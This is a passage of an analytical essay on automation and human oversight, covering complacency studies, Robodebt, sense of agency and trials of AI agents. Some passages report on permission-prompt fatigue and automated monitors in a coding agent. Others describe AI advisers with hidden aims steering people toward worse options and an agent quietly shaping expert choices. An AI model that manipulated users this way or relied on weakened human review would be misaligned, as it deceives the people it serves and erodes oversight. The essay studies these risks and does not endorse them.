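The stuck valve was different from both. Because it did not close, the automatic checklist stopped halfway, which is hard to overlook. Bainbridge recommended automation that fails obviously, and in this respect the crews had it. Jamieson and Skraaning's result may therefore apply more to faults that automation helps to reveal than to faults that it hides, like the failing engine on the China Airlines 747.

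Experimenters have rarely studied hidden faults. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of 164 driving studies, only two of which used a systemic failure. They have started to study such failures themselves. Skraaning's slides, published by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2024), list the kinds of scenario they are considering for a nuclear plant, including automation that conceals a fault in the process and automatic systems that work against each other. The team presented a second experiment of this kind in May 2025, according to the conference programme from IFE (2024), the Norwegian energy institute where Skraaning works.

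### Students and professionals

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone else. Two of these studied military personnel, one group doing a task outside their expertise and the other using a futuristic system for controlling several unmanned vehicles. The other two studied air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

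Automation had no consistent effect in those four experiments. Routine performance improved strongly with automation among the pilots, got worse in one of the military groups and did not change in the other two experiments. Awareness did not change significantly in any of the three experiments that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the meta-analysis may predict how students behave after a few hours of training, but is little help to designers of power plants.

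The meta-analysis included performance after a breakdown for only one group of professionals, the controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning are therefore right that the lumberjack effect lacks support from studies of skilled workers, but researchers had hardly tested it on them. The pilots' results also support the hypothesis more than the averages suggest. The pilots did better with an automated aid than without one when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong, which is the trade-off the hypothesis predicts. The meta-analysis left this result out of its failure measure, apparently because bad advice is not a complete breakdown.

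Professionals might resist the effect because they know what normal operation looks like, so an odd reading stands out. They also work in crews, where a colleague may notice what one person misses. They have procedures for many faults, whereas a student who has just lost the expert system has only a few hours' practice to fall back on. But simulator studies may overstate how well nuclear crews catch failures, because the crews know that researchers are watching and that something will probably go wrong, while the night shift in a real control room can go months without a serious fault.

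Endsley responds to doubts about studies that use students by pointing to real aircraft accidents involving experienced people. She reviewed a list of 26 automation-related accidents and incidents in aviation and judged that 58 per cent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that experts can have these problems too. But like the grounding of the Royal Majesty, they cannot show how often the problems occur, and the list leaves out accidents that automation prevented.

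### How much of the lumberjack effect survives

Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack effect as a universal prediction, which fails if more automation does not make things worse for real operators. Endsley argues that automation makes people more likely to be out of the loop when they are needed, and that the risk also depends on the task, the display, the training and their other work. Her version is more believable but harder to test, because a supporter can explain any negative result by saying that conditions were favourable. It is useful only if someone specifies those conditions in advance.

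Competing tasks are the best candidate. They made the difference in Parasuraman's experiments, and driving research suggests they matter there too. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews how drivers behave when the car controls its speed, or both its speed and steering. It found that drivers doing something else, such as watching a film, were less aware of the road with automation than when driving by hand. Automation could make drivers more aware if they had a reason to use their spare attention to look around. The clerk at step two has spare time because she no longer types in figures. Whether she notices more or less than before depends partly on whether her manager lets her spend that time on difficult files or gives her a second queue.

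Other driving research is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier experiments as mixed on whether partial automation changes a driver's workload and whether drivers look away from the road more, so we shouldn't expect a single number for automation's effect on people.

Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument about the general claim. A designer who knows only that a new system is more automated than the old one cannot reliably predict that skilled operators will handle failures worse. The case for a narrower claim is reasonably good. People often miss failures in automation that behaves steadily when they have other work to do, and people who have not been making the decisions tend to be slower to take them back. A manager considering step four would do better to ask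 how busy the clerk is, and whether a wrong refusal would look different from a right one, than to count the levels the office has moved up the automation scale.

None of these experiments tests the part of Bainbridge's argument about lost skill. The students had no long-practised skill to lose. The nuclear crews did, but each crew worked at all four levels of automation, so it brought the same training and experience to each. This design allows a fair comparison of the four levels but can't detect an effect that takes years to build up. To find such an effect, researchers would have to give the same fault to operators who had spent several years working with different amounts of automation.

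## Do small steps lower people's guard?

Experiments on the degree of automation usually give each person a fixed amount of help and see how they cope. The benefits office instead went from payslips to Monday summaries in five steps over several years, and nobody ever had to agree to the whole change. If the manager had proposed on the first day that software should refuse 96 claims a week without a person reading them, the clerk would probably have objected. It was easier to accept as a change from step four, when she already left many files unopened.

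Small steps could do damage in three ways. People may compare each step only with the last one and never notice how much has changed overall. Every step that goes well may raise their trust, so that they check less before the next. And a step may remove a check that is easy to drop but hard to restore, for instance when the office stops hiring clerks who can read a payslip. The first two would work by making people less attentive, but the third could leave an office unable to go back even if its staff noticed every change. The argument for gradual disempowerment relies on similar processes across a whole society.

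### Comparing each step with the last

At 400 decisions a week, wrong refusals in the office with the outdated rent limit rose from 8 a week to 48 over four years. The weekly number grew by about one each month, while chance alone would move it by three or more in either direction from week to week. Even a clerk who knew about every error could not have seen the trend from one week to the next, so this part of the danger exists even when people stay attentive.

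Growing authority is different, because everyone will notice when the "confirm" button disappears. Their reaction depends on what they compare the change with. Compared with step three, step four only saves the clerk a click that took a second, but compared with the days when she read every payslip, it gives up most of the checking the office used to do.

One experiment seemed to show that people are more likely to accept a change when it comes gradually. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people look at pictures of a jar of pennies and approve or reject estimates of its value. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to $14. For the other group, the estimates climbed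 by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same time. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual climb approved 52 per cent of them, and the other group approved 24 per cent.

Those approvals could mean that people had not noticed, or that they had noticed and gambled. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten chance of a check that would cost $5, so it was close to an even bet. In a second experiment, Gino and Bazerman stopped after 12 rounds and paid participants to estimate the jar's value accurately themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's averaged $10.23. The gradual increase had apparently shifted people's perception, but to well below $14, so some of them had probably approved estimates they did not believe.

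Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on the data behind papers they wrote with Gino, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies and that it did not confirm the original result. He also wrote that he never had the raw data for any of the paper's four studies. The experiment therefore deserves very little weight, even though its participants, much like the clerk, were approving work that somebody else had done.

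Research on people's own dishonesty gives conflicting results. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* describes four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. In the six experiments reported in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*, Reeck (2025) found that gradual change made it easier for people to fall into continuous cheating. Both papers concern people who profit from their own misconduct. Such people have reasons to notice or ignore gradual change that the clerk, who gains little from a wrong refusal, does not have.

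### A run of correct answers

People supervising automation might also relax because nothing has gone wrong. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people watched less closely when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of a growing record of success. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) came closer to isolating that effect.

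In the experiment, 88 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to deal with it. Participants could accept the diagnosis at once or first check it against a set of readings. The researchers had worked out which readings a person needed to be sure the diagnosis was right. The training included a warning that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect.

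Half of the students saw the aid give five correct diagnoses in a row, and the other half saw 20. Some students in each half also saw it make a mistake at the beginning of the session. After these correct diagnoses, the aid ended the session with a wrong one.

| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake by the aid | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
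| One mistake at the beginning | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Fifteen extra successes did not make people significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Students who had never seen the aid fail said they trusted it more as its successes added up, but they kept opening about 92 per cent of the necessary readings. Seeing one early mistake cut the share who accepted the wrong diagnosis from about 20 per cent to under 5 per cent, and those students kept checking almost everything even after 20 correct diagnoses had largely restored their trust. A manager who asked the clerk how much she trusts the software would therefore learn less than expected about how much she checks it.

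But people can open a reading without taking it in. Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading they needed, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Manzey and his co-authors call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They had found signs of it in an earlier experiment with 56 students, where people who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while people who missed it did not. Attention can therefore decline even when the number of checks stays steady. However, errors were no more common after 20 successes than after five, which suggests that attention did not decline much with experience.

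The experiment is too small and too short to rule out such a decline. Each cell of the table represents only 22 people, and the longest session lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work these effects develop over months and years. In the earlier experiment, students did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. The researchers regard this as a sensible way to save effort, which it was because somebody had listed the necessary readings in advance. The benefits office has no such list, so a clerk who stops looking at the dates on payslips may be skipping a necessary check while believing she is sensibly saving effort.

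The result about early mistakes is a problem for cautious automation. A careful manager starts with the simplest claims, where the software is least likely to go wrong. That protects the first claimants, but it also gives the clerk an unbroken record of success, the experience that left the students most exposed. To counter this, the office could include a few files with known errors in her first weeks.

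### Permission prompts in a coding agent

AI agents provide newer evidence on a much larger scale. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, long asked the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

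A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that a run of successes had not simply made them trust the agent. The two rates do not measure the same thing, however, because rejecting a plan is often a way to refine a request before work starts. Users still exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge, but these figures do not measure how many of the approved commands they should have stopped.

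By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed the agent to run programs in languages such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

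These rules are a small example of a check that people remove easily and don't restore. Clicking "don't ask again" saves a second now and every time afterwards. Deleting the rule would take hardly longer, but someone has to remember that it exists, and deleting it brings back the interruptions.

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command was blocked by 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had blocked. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about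 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is the best sign in this research that repetition makes people less careful. It has at least two explanations, because after 50 harmless requests testers were more tired and had also learned that the requests were safe. Some of the fall may also reflect which testers got that far, since those who click without reading reach the fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random.

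Even at the start, though, about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command, so most of the failure came before any gradual decline. The amount of automation also stayed the same throughout a session, so the experiment tests the effect of repeated approvals and provides little evidence about handing over authority in stages.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, and had nothing of their own to lose if the command ran. They knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made some more careful, but others may have assumed the point was to finish the coding. A developer whose company's database is at stake could do much better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that the automated check would become the default for most subscribers. The announcement also advertises that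 customers using the check produce about 25 per cent more code changes.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

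Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable, since a careful expert may catch problems that a bored tester would miss. But users would have to return to close reading for the few actions that matter most, after weeks of letting the software review actions for them.

### More freedom and more interruptions

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), gives a less gloomy picture of experienced users. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used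 it about ten times.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. A beginner approves each action in advance, so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. On this reading, approvals are a poor measure of oversight, and a user who never approves anything may have more control than one who approves everything without reading. The clerk would be in a similar position if she stopped confirming letters and spent the time investigating the strange ones.

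The less favourable reading is that people check less and have more to interrupt. A beginner can refuse a command when the agent asks for approval, and that refusal does not count as an interruption. Once the agent stops asking, users can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if people objected less often overall. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Because it counts interruptions per turn, if experienced users' turns last twice as long, 9 per cent of turns works out at slightly fewer interruptions per minute than beginners make.

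The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step alone or had changed the requirements. Many of these users were clearly paying attention, but few seem to have interrupted because they had caught something dangerous. To choose between the two readings, Anthropic would have to plant the same harmful action in the sessions of new and experienced users and see which group stopped it more often.

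The study suggests that users extend an agent's freedom gradually. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released a better model, as one would expect if users were slowly becoming bolder. But improvements to the product and its fast-growing user base could also explain the growth, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The default settings matter too, because Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so users could only drift towards less of it.

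### How Robodebt lost its human checks

A government department that has reorganised its work around automation cannot undo the change in seconds, as software users usually can with a setting. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran in several versions from early 2015 to late 2019 and used tax records to recover welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined how the scheme began and why it lasted.

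The welfare department had compared tax records with recipients' own declarations for years, but a mismatch only started an enquiry. Each year, staff selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, asked the recipient to explain and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. According to passages of the report reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) and the association Self-Employed Australia, the department then began to treat the tax figure as sufficient grounds for a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Officers no longer gathered the evidence, and recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty.

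If a recipient did not supply details, the department averaged the income over the period. Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars between January and June, then lost her job and claimed benefits from July. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight while on benefits. As with the bus driver's April wages, the total is right but assigned to the wrong dates. An officer who telephoned the employer would have learned the correct dates in minutes.

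The checks were removed in stages. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, lists a pilot in early 2015 and a version with "manual intervention" in its name, so staff still handled cases. An online version followed in 2016. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this version involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. Enquiries to employers therefore seem to have ended first, followed by the officer's own review of the case. Staff who dealt with complaints had little power left. A witness told a Senate inquiry that officials had blamed a computer for the calls about a debt and said that nobody could override them, according to an extract on barnoldlaw (2022).

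Many people noticed problems with robodebt. Recipients complained, the press took up their cases, and the Ombudsman investigated. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) has since re-examined these events in its inquiry into six people referred by the Royal Commission. There were also warnings inside the government. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes a February 2017 email in which an employee named Taylor wrote of "a very dramatic change" over 18 months in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. Taylor feared that somebody was misleading the department's head. In July 2017, an official at the tax office asked for an assurance about how the department was using its data.

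Taylor's choice of words counts against the idea that small steps hid what was happening. She compared the new process with the one she remembered, and to her the change was not gradual at all. So does the timing of the reviews, about four in five of which came after public criticism had begun. According to figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, the department carried out about 220,000 reviews under the online version before 2017 and about 929,000 under the two programs that followed.

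The cost of restoring the checks explains more. The later programs handled over 300,000 reviews a year, at least 15 times as many as officers had done by hand. To bring back the old enquiries, the department would have had to hire and train a large staff or give up most of the reviews, along with the savings the government had announced in its budget. A pilot with a few thousand cases would have been much easier to abandon.

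Even so, law and politics explain Robodebt better than inattention does. The scheme did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) notes in its overview of the findings. An alert officer who read every file but followed the averaging rule would also have raised unlawful debts, only more slowly. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commissioner's dismay at "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, 13 come from its chapter on government lawyers and two from its chapter on automated decisions. Automation did let the harm spread further, because a department that needed an officer for each case could not have pursued hundreds of thousands of people.

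Australia's Robodebt scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which also blamed ministers of the opposing party for ignoring repeated warnings. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

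New safeguards have been slower to arrive. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them, and the government accepted both, at least in principle, in November 2023. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), neither existed as of April 2026. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes. The Royal Commission also wanted managers to consult frontline staff about new programs and respond to what they report, which would cost less than a new audit body and would have provided a channel for Taylor's warning.

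### The missing experiment

None of this research compares gradual with sudden automation of the same task, and such an experiment may not exist. Without one, nobody can say how much of the clerk's trouble at step five comes from getting there gradually and how much from the level of automation at that step.

Small steps could even be safer. The clerk has time to learn what each new function does before the next one arrives, and the manager can stop after any step that goes badly. A clerk who went straight from payslips to Monday summaries might be more suspicious of the software, but she would understand it less.

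The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues has most of what a laboratory test of gradual automation would need. One of its aids only diagnosed faults, another also listed the repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed them. Each student worked by hand and then with a single aid. A new version could move some students through all three aids in turn and others straight to the most automated one, and then give everyone the same wrong diagnosis. Students in the gradual group would have spent less time with the final aid, so the researchers would need two groups that went straight to it, one that switched early and one that switched late.

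A laboratory study lasting a few hours cannot reproduce the way an organisation loses staff and skills, so that part would have to be tested in real offices. A government that planned to introduce software in 40 benefits offices could randomly choose half of them to go through the steps over three years and move the others straight to the final arrangement. It could put the same faulty files into every office's queue and count how many the clerks stopped. Afterwards it could ask some offices in each group to go back to reading payslips for a month and record how long they took to manage it.

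## Do people notice that they have lost control?

Whether people who oversee an automated system object to losing control depends partly on whether their sense of control falls when their actual control does. A clerk who believes she still decides the claims has no reason to ask for the payslips back. The operators who switched their plant to manual at night could object because they knew what they had lost to automation.

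People's sense of control does not always match how much control they have. The nuclear crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator felt more out of the loop as automation increased, although they handled the stuck valve about as well as before. If that feeling was mistaken, it did little harm. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because people who wrongly feel in control will not try to regain control.

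### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure people's sense of control is to ask them to rate, for example from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt that they caused something. But people may work out what their role was instead of reporting a feeling, and their answers depend on what they are asked. At step three, for example, the clerk could truthfully say that she sends every letter and that the software writes them.

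Psychologists therefore also measure the sense of control indirectly, without asking people about it. They use intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes the usual method. In one condition, people press a key, which causes a tone. In a baseline condition, the key press and the tone occur in separate trials. People say when each event happened, and the researcher compares their answers between the two conditions.

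Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the press, and a person times both events correctly in the baseline condition. When the press causes the tone, the same person might judge the press to be 20 milliseconds later than it was and the tone 50 milliseconds earlier. The interval then seems to last 180 milliseconds, and the 70-millisecond difference is the binding effect.

Patrick Haggard and colleagues originally linked this effect to intention. When they made people's fingers move with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the interval between the movement and the tone seemed longer, not shorter. Researchers then began to use binding as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world.

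### Four ways to avoid another aircraft

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to test how automation affects this feeling. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them skilled at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the route, the computer detected the conflict. The participant or the computer then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The division of these steps between them varied.

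| Degree of automation | Chose the heading | Set the heading | Engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant faced nine conflicts at each level of automation, with the levels in random order. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press, showing whether the manoeuvre had worked. Under full automation, where nobody pressed a button, a green light and a sound marked the start of the delay. Participants estimated the delay each time. At the end of each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

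The ratings fell with every increase in automation, and the estimated delays grew. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a sign of weaker binding, and so of a gradual loss of the sense of agency. The estimates changed significantly with automation only at the two longer real delays, not at 750 milliseconds.

The two measures also correlated strongly within each person (average −0.84). But each correlation used only four points, one per level, and any two measures that change steadily from level to level will correlate strongly. The figure therefore adds little evidence beyond the two trends.

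At each of the three lower levels, the manoeuvre began only when the participant pressed the button, so participants had the same power to hold it back and made the same movement to start it. Yet they felt they had caused it less when the computer had chosen the heading. The clerk at step three is in a similar position. On this evidence, she would feel less in charge as soon as the software filled in the answer, even though she still pressed "confirm" 80 times a day.

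That is mildly encouraging, since it means people can sense a loss of control even when their formal authority hasn't changed. But the difference was hard for participants to miss, because they tried all four arrangements in a single session and either got a heading from the screen or had to find one themselves. The clerk moves from one arrangement to the next over several years, and nobody asks her to rate each one.

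### What the time estimates measure

The psychologist Marc Buehner argues that binding depends on causation rather than intentional action. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*, the effect appears whenever people link a cause to an effect, even when researchers control for agency and intention. If so, a short estimate of the time between two events shows only that someone believes one caused the other, not that they feel they caused it themselves.

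Several findings support Buehner. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports an experiment with children aged 4 to 11 in which binding was about as strong when a machine started the action as when the child did. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports that adults also show binding when they watch someone else move, although it still mattered whether the movement looked intentional. The effect of the magnetic pulse may also have a causal explanation. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* derives both the shortened and the lengthened intervals from a judgement of causation combined with uncertainty about when the two events occurred.

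Adults may still show more binding for their own actions than for other people's, but the evidence is mixed. Intention could therefore strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

A strict version of the causal view does not easily explain the aircraft experiment. Engaging the new heading resolved the conflict at every level of automation, whoever engaged it, so one might expect equally strong binding throughout. A defender could reply that binding depends on how strongly people *perceive* the causal link. Someone who has worked out a heading expects the button press to solve the problem, while someone watching a green light may see only two signals in a row. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the experiment partly in this way, concluding that automation weakened people's perception of cause and effect. Attention could also explain the result, since a participant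 with nothing else to do could concentrate on the delay, which may have made it seem longer.

If Buehner is right, the time estimates are not independent evidence that automation reduced the sense of control. The remaining evidence is the direct ratings, one per level of automation from each of 13 people. These support the modest conclusion that people can tell when a machine has taken over work they were doing a few minutes earlier. The time estimates would be of little use in the benefits office anyway, because they concern delays of up to a few seconds and the clerk's letters go out the next working day.

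The ratings also don't show whether a stronger sense of agency makes anyone a better overseer. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that losing this sense helps cause the out-of-the-loop problem. If so, designers would have a reason to restore it, for example with better displays. Berberian and colleagues also hope to find ways to strengthen it, but they left its connection with performance for later research. Strengthening it without restoring any control would be a mistake, because the clerk's feeling that something is missing may be her only warning that she has lost control.

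### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The participants in the aircraft experiment knew which decisions the computer had made. People often talk a decision through with an AI agent and then make it themselves, so it is harder to tell whose decision it was. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much such an agent shapes expert judgement.

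In one study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

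The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- which of two standard statistical methods to use to compare farms;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service;
- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by how much they produce.

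A coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, participants sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This means about 86 per cent chose a given option when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined roughly 72 of every 100 choices, and the other 28 would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured.

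The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 recommendations, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The agent also had less room to persuade the analyst by then, because the analyst already had an estimate that favoured one side.

But the estimate depended on the earlier choices. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6 per cent but yield per unit of cost by only 1 per cent. An analyst who has chosen the first measure will recommend extending the service, while one who has chosen the second will recommend ending it, each in line with their own results. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical choices predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Four coin flips can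 fall in 16 ways, which leaves about three participants for each, so this result needs repeating with more people. If it holds, people who want to keep control need to watch the earlier choices as well as the final decision. The bus driver's refusal likewise followed sensibly from an April total that nobody had examined.

### What the analysts knew

After the task, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

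These people were still paying attention. They knew which measure and method they had used and could have described the analysis to the cooperative's board. But many may not have known how easily they would have chosen differently. If the coin had landed the other way, an analyst who explained why yield per hectare was the right measure would probably have argued just as fluently for yield per unit of cost.

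The 15 per cent is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. People justifying a choice usually give their reasons without saying where those reasons came from. Some participants may have known that the agent had persuaded them but thought this irrelevant. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* leaves open whether they were persuaded or simply went along. They also could not have guessed that a coin toss had determined the agent's position, and the German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that none of them did.

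The ownership rating is harder to explain away, because people had to compare their own part with the agent's. Yet a person can reasonably call a recommendation their own because they signed it and could have changed it. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

It would be more direct to ask participants what they would have chosen if the agent had argued for the other option. The researchers could check the answers for the group as a whole, because a coin flip decided which option each participant's agent argued for on each choice, so about half argued for each. If most participants said they would have chosen the same option regardless, they would be wrong as a group, even if each of them was sincere.

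An older experiment without AI came closer to this. Researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices, and The Transmitter reports that these prices swayed their valuations as much as those of students. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement. The estate agents were wrong about their own reasoning when asked about it, whereas most of the analysts had merely not mentioned the AI agent.

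### Changing one's mind

Some participants had taken a side before the agent stated its own. When the agent then disagreed, 60 per cent switched, according to KIberblick. The estimated effect of disagreement in the trial was 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7 per cent switched when the agent agreed. Already having an opinion therefore gave limited protection against the agent's influence. But this comparison probably involves few decisions, because the agent stated its side first in 77 per cent of cases.

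People who give up a stated view after hearing an objection are also likely to know it. Unnoticed influence is more plausible in the 39 per cent of decisions where participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, because they had no earlier opinion to compare with the outcome and so no change of mind to notice. KIberblick compares the agent's early statement to an anchor, the psychologists' term for a first number or suggestion that pulls later judgements towards it.

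A person can be persuaded by a good argument without losing control. If a colleague showed the clerk that the April total contained two months' wages, the clerk would change her decision and have more control over it than before. The analysts also kept actual control, because they could have told the agent at any moment to use the other measure. Both options were defensible, so no single choice was a mistake.

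The agent seldom told the analysts why a competent person might prefer the other option, and the analysts often did not ask. Someone who accepts the first side they hear, rather than judging between both, leaves the decision to whoever arranged the order, even if every argument was honest.

An agent's habit of choosing one of two good options may do no harm when one analyst uses it, but it matters more when thousands do. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Human analysts working separately would probably have disagreed about some of them, and their disagreement would have warned the cooperative that the answer depended on debatable choices. If the analysts all used the same agent, their reports could agree only because of its habits.

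When an AI gives bad advice, a shift in people's preferences towards that advice is harder to attribute to good arguments. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options for everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet 76 to 87 per cent of participants called these advisers helpful.

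That influence was not sound persuasion, because the researchers had designed the promoted options to be worse. In the financial decisions, though, 97.5 per cent of people found the neutral adviser helpful, so some of those given a misaligned adviser seem to have sensed that something was wrong. Helpfulness ratings are also weak evidence of whether people knew that their preferences had changed.

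### How far to trust the trial

The trial probably overstates the effect of an ordinary agent, because Herdağdelen and colleagues told theirs to argue for one side. An ordinary agent may pick the same option on nearly every run but still mention the alternative, or drop its suggestion as soon as the user hesitates. The 86 per cent figure measures how far people will follow an agent that makes an honest, one-sided case, not how far they follow the agents they use every day.

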